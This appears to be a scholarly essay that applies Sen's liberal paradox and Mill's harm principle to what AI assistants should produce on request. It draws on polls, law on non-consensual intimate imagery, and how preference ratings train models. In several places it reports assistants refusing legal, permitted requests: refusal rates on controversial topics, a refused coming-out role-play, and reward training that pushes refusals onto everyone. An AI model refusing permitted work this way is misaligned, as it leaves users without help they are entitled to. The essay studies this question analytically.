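The usual AI dispute does not produce a conflict even under the strong principle. Suppose every requester cares only about having their own assistant on, and every objector wants all assistants off, including their own whatever the others receive. A circle cannot include a requester's decision, because that decision would improve the requester's own outcome and no later step could make it worse again. The only rights left to use are those of objectors who turn their own assistants off. Nobody opposes those steps or the ones that come from the Pareto principle,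 so nobody opposes any step in the circle, and at least one person strictly prefers one of them. That person would have to prefer some state to itself, which is impossible, so no such circle can exist.

The argument holds for any number of requesters and objectors. It fails if some users want to push explicit fiction on people who dislike it, as Ben does, or want for themselves what they would deny to others, as the two political partisans do.

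### A veto as a rival right

Objectors often want the power to stop an AI system from giving an output to anyone, including people outside their group. This power is a collective veto, which is not part of Sen's theorem. NCOSE asked OpenAI to abandon its plan for adult content, but OpenAI could refuse. NCOSE would have had a veto if OpenAI had bound itself to comply.

In Sen's terms, a collective veto makes a group decisive, at least in one direction. Suppose two states differ only in Ana's entry, and Ana wants her story, as she did at the start. If everyone in the group prefers the state in which her entry is off, society must rank that state higher. But if Ana is decisive over the same two states, society must also rank the other one higher, which is a contradiction. This is the first case in Sen's proof, with the group in place of the second person, and it requires neither a third state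 nor the Pareto principle.

The conflict remains even if the group's veto is slightly weaker. Suppose the group can prevent society from ranking "on" above "off" but cannot make it rank "off" higher. Society could then rank the two equally, but a tie would violate Ana's right, which requires "on" to rank strictly above "off".

A veto contradicts Ana's right if the group holding it can act without her agreement, whether that group is Ben alone or a million people. If the group consists of everybody, including Ana, it can use the veto only when she agrees. The veto is then just the weak Pareto principle applied to this pair of states, and it never conflicts with her right over the same pair. Whether many mild objections might together outweigh one request is a separate question.

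A collective veto therefore differs from the preferences in the story of the book. Prude and Lewd each had a right, and their rights conflicted only in combination with a unanimous preference. With a veto, somebody has to decide whether the right belongs to the group or to the person making the request. Social choice theory permits either answer, because decisiveness need not rest on privacy. Piggins and Salerno suggest that a university might make a professor decisive between two job candidates because the professor has written papers with both and knows them best. A legislature might similarly defend a veto over some AI outputs by arguing that a group of experts can judge them better than the person who asks. It would then have to argue that Ana's request is not hers to decide, or not hers alone. Sen's theorem neither supports nor undermines that argument.

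### Millions of users

A company with millions of users almost certainly has some who do not care what other people's assistants write. One such person is enough to rule out every preference cycle that depends on the weak Pareto principle. The preferences that produce the conflict in Sen's original theorem are therefore logically possible but very unlikely among so many users.

Blau had conjectured that the conflict would become rarer as the number of people grew, but the simulations Dougherty and Edward ran to test this seem at first to show the opposite. Dougherty and Edward scattered 50 states at random over a square, gave each simulated person a favourite point, and assumed that people prefer states nearer to their own point. They then made each person decisive over randomly chosen pairs of states. When each person had one pair, a contradiction occurred in 1.5% of trials with three people,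 27.4% with 41 and 70.3% with 60. When each of 41 people had ten pairs, practically every trial produced a contradiction.

Unanimous preferences, however, nearly disappeared as the groups grew. With three people, an average of 432 of the 1,225 possible pairs of states had one state that everybody preferred, but with 41 people the average was only 3.7. Dougherty and Edward conclude that in the larger groups the rights mainly conflicted with each other. This happened because the program could make a person decisive over any two states, including states that differed in ways that were none of that person's business. The entries in our list of private answers are different, and users' rights over them never conflict as long as each user wants the same thing for themselves whatever the others receive. For private requests, the simulation's most relevant result is therefore that unanimity becomes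 rare, which supports Blau's conjecture for the weak principle. The simulation doesn't show whether the conjecture holds for the strong principle, because ties almost never occur when people rank states by distance.

*The effect of unconditional preferences* also finds that, when preferences are drawn at random under a much milder restriction, the probability of a circle approaches one as the number of non-private features in the social states increases. A default that applies to every user is one such feature. The result is for random preferences rather than those of actual users, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that what holds for private entries also holds for an assistant's common settings.

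Sen's theorem still refutes two general claims about large populations. The first is that the outcome is always efficient if everyone is free to decide their own private affairs. Economists' standard proofs that markets are efficient assume that people care only about their own consumption. If a hundred million users fit that assumption, adding one pair like the second Ana and Ben is enough to make the rights outcome inefficient.

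A society that insists on efficiency does not necessarily protect liberty. The state (on, off) is efficient, but in it Ana receives fiction she does not want and Ben is denied fiction he does want. Efficiency fails to protect the requester for a simpler reason in the more usual dispute, where, as in the first example, Ana wants her story and Ben wants both assistants off. Forbidding the story is efficient because lifting the ban would make Ben worse off. Letting Ana decide is also efficient because a ban would make her worse off. A legislature that cares only about efficiency therefore has no reason to choose one over the other.

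## Telling a nosy preference from a complaint of harm

If efficiency does not settle the choice between Ana's story and Ben's ban, a legislature has to ask what Ben is objecting to. Suppose Ana has her assistant read the story aloud at midnight, and Ben hears it through the wall and cannot sleep. Any liberal would listen to this complaint, because Ana's choice has brought noise into Ben's home. If she then puts on headphones and Ben is satisfied, he was objecting only to the noise, but if he still wants the assistant to refuse her, he has a nosy preference.

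### An exact definition

Write a social state as a list x = (x₀, x₁, …, xₙ), where x₀ contains the public features and xᵢ contains everything in person *i*'s personal sphere. Person *i* has a nosy preference about another person *j* if there are two states x and y such that

- x and y are the same in every entry except *j*'s, and
- *i* strictly prefers x to y.

For this to work, Ben's entry must cover his sleep, income, safety and whatever else is his, as well as what his own assistant gives him. A story that Ben hears through the wall then changes both his entry and Ana's, while a story Ana plays in headphones changes only hers. Many objectors have both kinds of preference. Ben might mind the noise a great deal and the story itself a little.

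A nosy preference need not be unkind. A friend who is simply glad that Ana has stories she enjoys has one, and so does someone who wants Ben to use the same settings as everybody else because they find uniformity pleasing.

The definition also leaves out people's reasons, because a ranking does not record them. In a column for Econlib, the economist Pedro Schwartz describes Prude as unwilling to let Lewd be "further corrupted" by the novel. That makes Prude a paternalist, someone who wants to overrule Lwed for Lewd's own good. A Prude who merely resented Lewd's pleasure would rank the three states the same way.

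Paternalism is therefore one kind of nosy preference, but unlike disgust, it rests on a claim that evidence can test. If Ben objects because he thinks explicit stories make Ana lonely, evidence that they don't should change his mind. NCOSE's claim about the mental health of chatbot users was also paternalistic where the users were adults, because it concerned their own spheres. It may still be true, and it is a good reason to warn them.

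In *Are All Preferences Nosy?*, Graham doubts that nosy preferences form a distinct class. Graham argues that an action's moral significance depends on what had to happen first to make it possible, as well as on its consequences, and that something similar holds for preferences. Anyone who wants to exclude nosy preferences must appeal partly to the consequences of acting on them, but other preferences share some of the objectionable features. Ana's request, for example, uses electricity, earns money for a company and depends on a model that learned from other people's books.

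Defining a nosy preference as one that affects other people would make nearly every preference nosy, so the definition above depends instead on what the preference is about. Ana's wish is about her own entry, even if satisfying it has effects elsewhere. Anyone whose entry changes as a result can complain about those effects without being nosy.

### Taking offence at what one never sees

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill discussed objectors like Ben in his 1859 essay on liberty. Some people, he wrote, regard any conduct they find distasteful as an injury to themselves. His example was a religious bigot who, when accused of disregarding other people's religious feelings, replies that they disregard his by persisting in their worship. Mill denied that a person's feeling for his own opinion is on a par with another's offence at his holding it, any more than an owner's desire to keep his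 purse is on a par with a thief's desire to take it.

Mill's comparison with the thief assumes what is in dispute. We give the thief's desire less weight because we already know who owns the purse. Someone who believes that Ana's reading is the community's business can agree with Mill about thieves and still deny that Ben is like one.

Mill had another argument that does not depend on this assumption. When a majority judges conduct that affects its own members, it is judging its own interests, about which it is often right. When it judges what someone does in private, it usually considers only its own taste and ignores that person's pleasure or convenience, so it is as likely to be wrong as right. This argument should carry some weight even with people who are unsure where one person's sphere ends, because it is about how well majorities judge. Mill's view still allows Ben to avoid people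 whose habits he dislikes, warn others about them and try to persuade them to change, but not to force them.

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg later distinguished two kinds of offence in *Offense to Others* (1985). People can be offended by something they see, hear or smell, such as a couple having sex on a bus, or by merely knowing that something is happening out of sight. A passenger's complaint about the couple is not nosy, because what the passenger has to look at is part of the passenger's own sphere. Offence at bare knowledge is a nosy preference with strong feeling attached. Feinberg observed that people offended in this way do not usually think anyone has wronged them personally. They are offended because they think the act is wrong, so a law that claimed to protect them from offence would really be a law against the supposed wrong.

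### Hillinger and Lapham's liberalism

Economists have a professional reason to give these distinctions less weight, because they often measure a person's welfare by how far the world satisfies that person's preferences. On this measure, Ben loses something when Ana reads her story, just as he would if factory smoke came in through his window. Schwartz's column treats Prude's worry about the novel as a worry about "external effects", the term economists also use for the effects of smoke.

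In 1971 Hillinger and Lapham, critics of Sen, built an account of liberalism on this idea. Sen quotes them as saying that when one person's choices "impinge on the welfare of others" there is no general presumption in favour of freedom. In such cases they could conceive of no principle of liberalism that would leave certain actions to individuals regardless of what the majority preferred. On this view, if Ben's dislike of Ana's reading reduces his welfare, her freedom to read has no special standing, and she and her neighbours could settle the matter by vote.

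In his reply, Sen accepted that the practical importance of his theorem depends on how one understands liberalism. But he argued that Hillinger and Lapham's version requires nothing beyond the Pareto principle. It protects Ana's choice only when nobody prefers the alternative, and in those cases the strong Pareto principle already ranks her preferred state higher. Sen wrote that a typical problem for a liberal arises when a person wants to read a book, wear a dress or express a view and others, perhaps everybody else, think that the person should not. Hillinger and Lapham's principle, which Sen called an "empty box", would not protect the person in any of these cases.

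Sen's argument succeeds if "welfare" means the satisfaction of preferences. If it means something narrower, such as health, safety and income, Hillinger and Lapham's sentence is much more reasonable and close to Mill's view. Few liberals think people should be presumed free to damage their neighbours' health. The disagreement is therefore about whether Ben is worse off merely because Ana does something he would rather she didn't.

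### Green's two rankings

Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, separates these two meanings of welfare by giving each person two rankings of the social states. One ranks the states by the person's preferences, and the other by how well they serve the person's objective interests. Green deliberately does not define these interests, which might include health, income or whatever else one thinks makes a life go well.

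Start from a state y and consider a change to x. In Green's terms, x is a "liberal successor" of y if there is some group of people for which two things hold:

- everyone in the group likes x at least as much as y, and someone in it likes x more; and
- x serves the interests of everyone outside the group at least as well as y does.

This is Mill's idea that people may do as they please, alone or together, if they don't damage the interests of others. If the group is the whole society, nobody is outside it, and the change is one that the strong Pareto principle favours, called a "Pareto improvement". Every Pareto improvement is therefore a liberal successor.

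A liberal successor need not be a Pareto improvement. When Ana gets her story, she prefers the new state and Ben's interests are unchanged, so the new state is a liberal successor of the old one. It is not a Pareto improvement, because Ben dislikes it. But if we treat anything Ben dislikes as against his interests, the new state fails the second condition, and the only liberal successors left are Pareto improvements. Hillinger and Lapham's liberalism leads to the same result.

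Green's main theorem is that Mill's principle and the Pareto principle can also agree when preferences and interests differ. This requires several assumptions, some of them technical. Three matter most here:

1. When two states serve everyone else's interests equally well, each person prefers the one that serves their own interests better.
2. If x serves a person's interests at least as well as y, and everyone else likes x at least as much as y, then that person does too. Green calls this "nonpaternalism".
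3. People agree about how much a given change matters to each person's interests, for example whether moving from a hovel to a cottage helps someone more than moving from a mansion to a palace.

Given these assumptions, a change is a liberal successor exactly when it is a Pareto improvement. This result is useful in ordinary economic policy. For example, some people argue that governments should give the poor cash instead of public housing because cash respects their right to decide, and others because it is more efficient. Green suggests that, for competent adults, the two arguments will usually support the same policies.

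The second assumption requires Ben to like the state in which Ana has her story at least as much as the one in which she doesn't, because his interests are the same in both and Ana prefers having it. He does not, so the theorem applies only to a society without objectors like him and does not resolve Sen's conflict. The name "nonpaternalism" is misleading, because Ben need not care about Ana's good at all. Green points out that the condition can apply to cases that have nothing to do with paternalism, and mentions Sen's two readers.

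The first assumption also excludes some ordinary requesters. Ana's reading doesn't affect Ben's interests, so the assumption requires her to want whatever better serves her own. If she wants the stories even though they keep her up too late, she violates it. The third assumption is doubtful wherever people disagree about what makes a good life. Green expects such difficulties over schooling and medical research, and they seem just as likely over erotic fiction.

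Without these assumptions, Mill's principle can also produce a circle. Suppose that the interests of the two neighbours who would both rather swap each depend only on their own setting. Either may then change their own setting, since this doesn't affect the other's interests, and they may swap by agreement. The principle therefore permits a move out of each of the four states, and the moves form the same circles as before.

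Permitted changes can form a circle without contradiction, just as one may be free to walk up a street and free to walk back. But Green also proposes a standard of "liberal efficiency", under which a government should not choose a state if Mill's principle would allow some group to replace it with another. None of the four states meets this standard.

Another of Green's examples applies Mill's principle to a setting that everybody shares. In an AI version, one dial makes an assistant blunter or gentler for all four of its users. Two of them like it blunt, although a gentle assistant would serve them better. The other two like it gentle, although a blunt one would serve them better. Any turn of the dial pleases two users and serves the interests of the other two, so the principle permits every turn in either direction, even though none is a Pareto improvement. This is a reason to reserve Mill's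 principle for private answers and to expect little from it when a company sets a common default.

### Private erotica and the graded essay

The definition settles the question when everyone agrees on what belongs to whom and what the request changes. Ana's story about two fictional adults is such a case. Only her entry changes, so Ben's objection is nosy, and it would be just as nosy however many people shared it or however strongly they felt.

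An objection to the system that produces such stories may be different. ChatGPT often misjudged its users' ages, so a parent may reasonably worry that an adult mode will reach a fourteen-year-old. Mill applied his principle only to adults, and most people think parents have some say over what a child reads. The parent's complaint is about what the child reads, not what Ana reads. One could test for a hidden nosy preference by asking whether the parent would still object to Ana's story if the age checks were perfect.

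The case of a student who has an AI system write an essay for a graded class is equally clear, but the answer is the opposite. Suppose the teacher gives the top grade to the best six essays. If a student who would have come seventh comes fourth with an AI-written essay, the student who would have come sixth loses the top grade and therefore has a complaint about their own entry. If the teacher does not limit the number of top grades, the complaint is weaker, but the teacher has still certified work that the student using AI did not do, and employers may rely on that certification.

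The student harms classmates by handing the essay in, not by asking for it. If the student requests the same essay, learns from it and then writes their own, no classmate loses anything. This supports a rule about what students may submit more directly than it supports a rule that assistants must refuse to write essays.

### The worried spouse and the coarser society

Whether other objections are nosy depends on the facts. Suppose a man spends his evenings talking to a companion chatbot, which plays the part of a friend or lover, and his wife is unhappy about it. If he has stopped spending time with her, pays for the chatbot with money they need, tells the company that runs it things she told him in confidence, or promised her a kind of faithfulness that rules it out, then his use of it has changed her life and her complaint is not nosy.

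Mill considered a similar case, in which a man grieves his family by taking up a bad habit. He thought the man deserves reproach for his lack of consideration, not for the habit itself, but that the matter is no longer private if he also breaks a definite obligation, such as supporting his children. If none of this applies and the wife would simply rather her husband didn't have a chatbot, her preference looks nosy, though spouses may reasonably claim some say over each other's private lives that neighbours cannot. Even then, her claim is only against her husband, so it gives strangers no claim and does not justify denying companion chatbots to everybody else.

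Some objectors say that no single story does any harm, but that millions of private uses together make public life coarser. In the notation above, they believe the public entry x₀ depends on everyone's private entries. If they are right, their objection is not nosy, because it concerns a change in x₀, which everyone has to live with.

A claimed harm may not be real. Mill thought society should act only on definite damage, or a definite risk of it, and should tolerate merely conjectural injuries for the sake of freedom. His standard may be too strict for harms that show up only in statistics. If ten million people's private use of AI led to a hundred extra assaults a year, no single user could be blamed for any of them, but there would still be a hundred victims. An objector with evidence of this would be complaining of harm, but we would still have to ask whether preventing it justified the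 restriction.

Sometimes, though, "coarser" means only that more people privately enjoy things the objector finds vulgar. These pleasures are still private, even if the objector calls their sum "public life". In Mill's time a temperance organisation claimed that the sale of alcohol violated its members' "social rights", partly by weakening and demoralising society. Mill replied that such a right would entitle everyone to demand that everyone else behave perfectly. It is fair to ask someone who fears a coarser society what new things they expect to encounter outside their own home.

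### Sacred images and sexual images of real people

Sometimes people agree on the facts but disagree about what lies in whose personal sphere. Suppose a man has an image generator make a picture that mocks a sacred figure, keeps it on his phone and never shows anyone. If the picture lies in his own sphere, a believer's objection to it is nosy. But the believer may think that the picture wrongs God, and that nobody's personal sphere includes a right to do that.

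Mill answered that offences against the gods are the gods' own concern, and that society would first have to prove it had been commissioned to avenge them. This will convince people who think the law should deal only with wrongs to human beings, but it need not convince a devout legislator. Anyone who calls the believer's objection nosy takes a side on this question, and I don't think the definition alone can justify doing so.

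If a community keeps a sacred design secret and the AI model learned it from a stolen photograph, however, the community has a complaint that does not depend on its theology. The community controlled who saw the design, and each image the model produces shows it to one more outsider.

Suppose Ben uses an image generator to make a realistic sexual picture of Carla without her consent, and never shows it to anyone. A person's sphere can include things they are unaware of, since a man who secretly films a woman undressing surely wrongs her even if she never finds out. So the picture could affect Carla's sphere even if it never leaks and changes nothing she experiences. But few people would give Carla a say over Ben's daydreams. The picture resembles both cases. Like the film, it exists outside Ben's head, looks real and could be copied, but like a daydream, it reveals nothing true about her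 body.

The law of England and Wales protects Carla. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, it is an offence to intentionally create an image that appears to be a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state, if that adult does not consent and the creator does not reasonably believe that they do. Requesting such an image is also an offence. Both offences came into force in February 2026. They apply even if nobody shares the image, and a reasonable excuse is a defence to either. They do not cover a written story about Carla or an obvious cartoon, because neither looks like a photograph or film.

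An amendment to the EU's AI Act bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The ban should affect the company that offers Ben the image generator more than Ben himself, because the Act mainly regulates companies that supply AI systems and people who use them professionally. Its definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use.

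Whether Ben commits a crime depends on his country's criminal law. A separate EU directive from 2024 gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making such an image of someone without their consent and then making it publicly accessible, if this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive sets a minimum, so a country may also criminalise making the image without sharing it.

The English offence depends on consent, so Carla, not the public, decides about the picture. If she agrees to it, Ben commits no offence under this law, and a neighbour who still objects has a nosy preference. Under laws against sexual images of children, by contrast, no child's agreement can make such an image lawful. In his reply to Hillinger and Lapham, Sen distinguished conditions that make the social ranking depend on individual preferences, as his own condition of liberalism does, from rules that fix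 the ranking whatever anyone prefers. A right to refuse a sexual image of oneself makes the ranking depend on that person's preference, while the prohibition on sexual images of children fixes it regardless of preferences.

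## Evidence from surveys and from the ratings that train AI

Pollsters have asked the public what AI tools should be allowed to do, and AI companies have collected people's judgments of their models' answers. Both show considerable opposition to things other people might ask for. It is much harder to tell how much of that opposition is nosy, meaning that it concerns only someone else's entry.

### What Americans would forbid

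In 2026 the polling company YouGov ran two surveys on the same 15 uses of AI, asking American adults whether "publicly available AI tools should or should not be allowed" to do them. For *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), YouGov interviewed 1,133 people on 8–10 January. For *AI Usage* (2026), it interviewed 1,082 people on 1–5 April and asked each person about ten of the 15 uses.

| Use of the AI tool | Should not be allowed, January | Should not be allowed, April | Should be allowed, April |
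|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content showing children | 92% | 92% | 2% |
| Sexual content showing real adults without their consent | 89% | 88% | 4% |
| Instructions for making weapons | 81% | 76% | 7% |
| Pictures that "undress" real adults down to underwear or swimwear | 80% | 76% | 11% |
| Recommending how to vote | 73% | 73% | 8% |
| Realistic images of public figures | 63% | 59% | 21% |
| Medical information short of a diagnosis | 54% | 54% | 27% |
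| Personalised legal advice | 49% | 45% | 27% |
| Advice on investments and finance | 35% | 34% | 39% |

The margin of error is 3.9 points for each full sample and larger for the separate uses in the April poll, so the two polls agree about as closely as one could expect.

The upper rows mostly concern harm to other people. A real adult shown in a sexual picture made without her consent has grounds to complain, and respondents can side with her without caring what the person who requested the picture enjoys. The lower rows are more interesting here because someone who asks about medicine or money usually bears the consequences of a bad answer. Even so, a majority would stop AI tools from giving medical information short of a diagnosis.

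Some of that majority would apparently forbid others what they allow themselves. In the April survey, 30% of people said they had used AI to get health advice, another 22% would consider it, and 42% had not used it and would not consider it. If 54% would forbid medical information and only 42% rule out health advice for themselves, then at least 12% of adults would forbid the first without ruling out the second, allowing for sampling error and the slightly different wording. These people would deny everyone something close to what they have used, might use or are unsure about. Paternalism could explain this, since a person may trust herself to check a chatbot's claim with a doctor and doubt that her neighbours will. But some of them may have tried it, received bad advice and decided that nobody, including themselves, should rely on it.

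Objections come from both parties. In January, 59% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans opposed AI tools giving medical information, and 74% and 78% opposed them recommending how to vote. On medical information, the difference between the sexes was larger, with 61% of women and 45% of men opposed.

None of YouGov's 15 uses resembles Ana's story. The closest question comes from ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult ran for the American AI policy advocacy group on 13–15 February 2025, with 2,076 registered voters. When asked whether it was acceptable for technology companies to offer chatbots that form "romantic or erotic relationships with users", 24% agreed, 60% disagreed and the rest had no opinion. The next question was whether to bar under-16s from such chatbots, and 82% agreed. Respondents answered the first question before learning that they could address children's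 use separately, so some of the 60% may have been thinking of children.

The question also combines erotica with romance. After Altman announced his plans for ChatGPT, 404 Media quoted Amanda Askell, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, as saying that people often conflate the two. She worried more about romantic relationships because they could leave users vulnerable to the company. Someone who shares her worry could call the chatbots in ARI's question unacceptable without objecting to Ana's story. Campaigners sometimes go further than the poll's wording. According to 404 Media, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation said that nobody, including adults, should be allowed erotic roleplay with chatbots.

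### Religion and the flag in 33 countries

For the think tank The Future of Free Speech, YouGov and its partners surveyed people in 33 countries in October 2024 about content that offends people without physically harming them. In *Who in The World Supports Free Speech?* (2025), Skaaning and Krishnarajan report that average support for free speech across several issues ranges from 54% in the least supportive country to 88% in the most supportive. Support is lower and more divided for statements that offend minorities or the respondent's own religion, approve of homosexual relationships, or insult the national flag.

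AI-generated content gets even less support. The think tank's executive director summarised the results in *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, an article for the American free-speech group FIRE. In every country, fewer than half of respondents supported AI generating content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the flag. Deepfakes of politicians, which are realistic fabricated images or recordings, had the least support, at most 38% in any country. These figures don't show that most respondents were opposed, since some may have had no opinion.

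Respondents also wanted stricter regulation of AI than of social media. In every country except Taiwan, the largest group wanted governments and technology companies to regulate AI together. More people favoured no regulation, or leaving it to the companies, for social media than for AI. Chatbots have meanwhile become more permissive. FIRE's article describes a test in which the think tank gave six chatbots 268 prompts on controversial but legal topics. The chatbots refused more than 40% in 2024 and about 25% a year later.

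These results are closer than YouGov's to the case of the man who keeps a sacred image on his phone. But "generating" an offensive picture also includes making one and printing it on posters. A believer who objects may therefore be thinking of posters he would have to look at, which is not a nosy objection, rather than a picture on someone's phone that he would never see.

### Asking people about their own assistant

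Other researchers ask what people want for themselves. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024 for *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). Respondents rated how important four criteria were to them "when choosing AI-enabled services", from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

| Criterion | United States, average | Germany, average |
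|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

If Ana chooses an assistant because it refuses certain requests, she is deciding about her own AI use, and Sen's minimal liberalism would protect that decision. So a high average rating for safety does not by itself show that people want to restrict others.

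The safety criterion is still ambiguous, because answers to a question about the respondent's own purchase may include views about other people's purchases. A respondent who thinks it very important that their assistant cannot produce a bomb recipe is probably thinking of the danger other customers might pose, since hardly anyone needs protection from a recipe they would never ask for.

People who supported free speech more strongly gave slightly higher ratings for safety, by 0.08 points per step on the free-speech scale. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not think of AI output as human speech, and so do not extend free-speech protection to it. If so, someone could defend Lewd's right to buy the novel and see nothing illiberal in refusing Ana a story.

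### A question that would separate the reasons

Respondents who say an AI use "should not be allowed" may fear for the person who asks, for someone depicted, for children who get around an age check, or for the public if the output spreads. They may also distrust AI companies or doubt that chatbots are accurate. Their answer doesn't specify who should forbid the use, and a person could want a company to refuse a request without wanting the state to require it. In a poll that FIRE conducted in May 2025, 69% of respondents were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence critics of elected officials.

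Another problem is that asking whether something should be allowed is asking about rules, whereas Sen's theorem is about how people rank states. Ben might wish that Ana didn't have her story but still think the assistant should write it if she asks. Pollsters would count him among those who want to allow it, despite his nosy preference. Carla might not mind what Ana reads but favour a ban because she doubts that age checks work, and pollsters would count her as an objector.

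A survey could separate these reasons by describing one private request and varying the details at random:

1. Every respondent reads that Ana, an adult, has asked an assistant for an explicit story about two invented adults.
2. Three assurances are each included or left out at random: that children cannot use the service, that nobody but Ana will see the story, and that good studies have found no harm to readers like her. This produces 2³ = 8 versions.
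3. Respondents say whether the assistant should write the story.
4. They then say whether, leaving the rules aside, they would rather Ana had the story, would rather she didn't, or do not mind.

With 2,000 respondents, about 250 would read each version. The researchers would estimate the effect of one assurance by comparing the 1,000 people who read it with the 1,000 who did not, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points. If 60% wanted the assistant to refuse when the description gave no assurances and 25% when it gave all three, fears that the assurances removed would account for the 35-point difference. The remaining 25% would include people who object to the story itself, people who did not believe the assurances, and people who had some other harm in mind. Asking them why they still objected would help to tell these groups apart.

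Even this would not show how often Sen's conflict arises, because the conflict requires people who care more about whether someone else gets the story than about whether they get it themselves. Researchers would also have to ask respondents to suppose that exactly one of two people could receive the story, and whether they would rather get it themselves or have the other person get it. When Ana and Ben would both rather swap, each answers against their own taste. If almost nobody else does, Sen's conflict will be rare even if objectors are common.

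### Paying to limit someone else's choice

Survey respondents pay nothing to object, so one who barely cares and one who cares a great deal can both tick "should not be allowed". An experiment could measure the strength of their objections in money. Ben receives $10 and learns that a stranger, who has agreed to take part, has privately asked an assistant for an explicit story. Ben names the most he would pay to have the assistant refuse. The experimenter then draws a price at random between $0 and $10. If the price is no higher than Ben's figure, Ben pays the price and the assistant refuses. Otherwise, Ben keeps the $10 and the stranger gets the story.

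Ben does best by naming the most he would really pay to stop the story, because his figure decides only whether he pays, and the random draw decides how much. If stopping the story is worth $3 to him and he names $5, he may have to pay $4, while if he names $1, he may miss the chance to stop it for $2.

If Ben were willing to pay, that would at least show that his objection is more than a passing opinion. It would not prove that he has a nosy preference unless he also believed the assurances about harm and sharing. He could have a nosy preference and still be willing to pay nothing, because he may think it wrong to buy another person's obedience, or that the company should refuse without being paid.

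In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels had some participants decide which payments, differing in size and date, others could choose from. These participants often removed the smaller, earlier payments, even when they could give advice instead, and they believed this was good for the people whose choices they limited. They mainly steered others towards the choices they aspired to make themselves, rather than removing temptations they had trouble resisting. Those who interfered in the experiment were also more likely to support real paternalistic policies. The payments were part of the recipients' own entries, so the people who restricted them were acting on nosy preferences, though well-meaning ones. The experiment doesn't show whether people would also restrict a stranger's private fiction, because taking a smaller, earlier payment obviously means giving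 up money.

### How ratings become one policy

AI companies also learn about preferences from the human ratings they use to train their assistants. A model writes two or more answers to a request, a rater picks the best, and the company fits a reward model to many such choices. The company then trains the assistant to score higher on the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

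To turn choices into scores, companies usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer a to answer b is 1/(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))), where r is the score and e is about 2.718. The chance is 50% if the two answers have equal scores and about 73% if answer a scores one point higher than b. Companies then look for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

Suppose Ana makes the request, and the two answers are an explicit story and a polite refusal. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer the refusal, the reward model will score it about 0.4 points higher. Training then pushes the assistant towards refusing, and it may end up refusing such requests almost every time, whoever makes them, even though 40 raters preferred the story.

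Those 60 raters may have had different reasons. One might have thought the story badly written, another might never want one for herself, a third might have thought that Ana should not have one, and a fourth might have been following the company's instructions. All four choices look the same in the data. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) point out that such comparisons do not record why a rater preferred an answer or how strongly, and do not let raters separate their personal preferences from their view of the public good. OpenAI asked the raters who helped train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, but then reduced their judgments to a single score.

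The meaning of a rating also depends on who made the request. In Mishra's formal description of this training, the same person sends the request and judges the answer. For InstructGPT, raters mostly judged answers to requests that OpenAI's customers had typed. These raters were judging what somebody else should receive, so any nosy preferences they had could enter their choices directly. A rater who judges answers to her own requests is at least reporting what she wants when she asks. But the company pools her choices with everyone else's, so they still affect what Ana receives.

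### Defaults and answers on request

People can make these distinctions if researchers let them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave, regardless of the task. The answers, which averaged about 40 words, came from PRISM, a public dataset about people's preferences for AI. One researcher sorted them by the values they mentioned, and a second independently sorted a tenth of them. The two researchers' agreement was moderate (0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), so percentages based on this sorting are approximate.

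Many respondents wrote instructions with exceptions. One did not want aggressive or abusive language "unless expressly requested", and another thought the model should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". In this report's terms, these respondents set a public default and left each user's own entry to that user. Others wanted no exceptions. One wrote that the AI should never refuse to discuss a topic, and another that it should never recommend anything unfair or illegal.

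About 11% of respondents mentioned guardrails, the limits that companies put on what a model will produce. Of those who did, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them and 11% had mixed feelings. Some of those with mixed feelings wanted a warning that the user could override, or said that a system had flagged their own fiction. One person described their frustration when a model refused to role-play a conversation in which they came out to a transphobic parent.

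In YouGov's polls, by contrast, most respondents would forbid most of the uses listed. Part of the difference comes from the method, because a closed question prompts people to take a position on something they might never have brought up. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also note that short answers to an open question reflect whatever is on a person's mind. PRISM's wording also leads people to think about tasks they will give the AI themselves, while YouGov's is about tools that everyone can use. Neither result is a good measure of how many people would let others have answers that they do not want for themselves.

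Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that binary comparisons cannot capture the difference between what an AI should do by default and what it should do if asked. That seems a little too strong. If raters prefer a clean answer when the user has not asked for swearing and a coarse one when the user has, a reward model that takes the request into account can learn both preferences. But the comparisons do not record the view "I would not want this, but the user may have it". A rater who holds that view still has to choose between the story and the refusal, and the company cannot tell whether her choice reflects her own taste or what she thinks others should be allowed to have.

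### Mishra's three answers, checked

Mishra uses Sen's theorem and an example about a political party to argue that training on ratings overrides personal preferences. Rater A ranks the answer "complicated" first, "fascist" second and "not fascist" third. Rater B ranks "not fascist" first, "complicated" second and "fascist" third.

The social ranking 2, 3, 1 meets all of Mishra's conditions, as the first section showed. It is B's own ranking, because Mishra lets B decide both between 1 and 3 and between 2 and 3. Contrary to Mishra's claim, following only one rater cannot break the Pareto principle, because that rater shares any preference that everyone holds. Following B alone does break minimal liberalism, since A has no decision to make.

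Mishra justifies the first choice by saying that A should not be forced to reveal a political view, which suggests that Mishra meant A to decide between 1 and 3. Giving A that decision would not produce a contradiction either, because A also prefers 3 to 1. There are six ways to give A one pair of answers and B a different pair, and they can be checked one by one.

| A decides between | B decides between | What follows, with the shared preference for 3 over 1 |
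|---|---|---|
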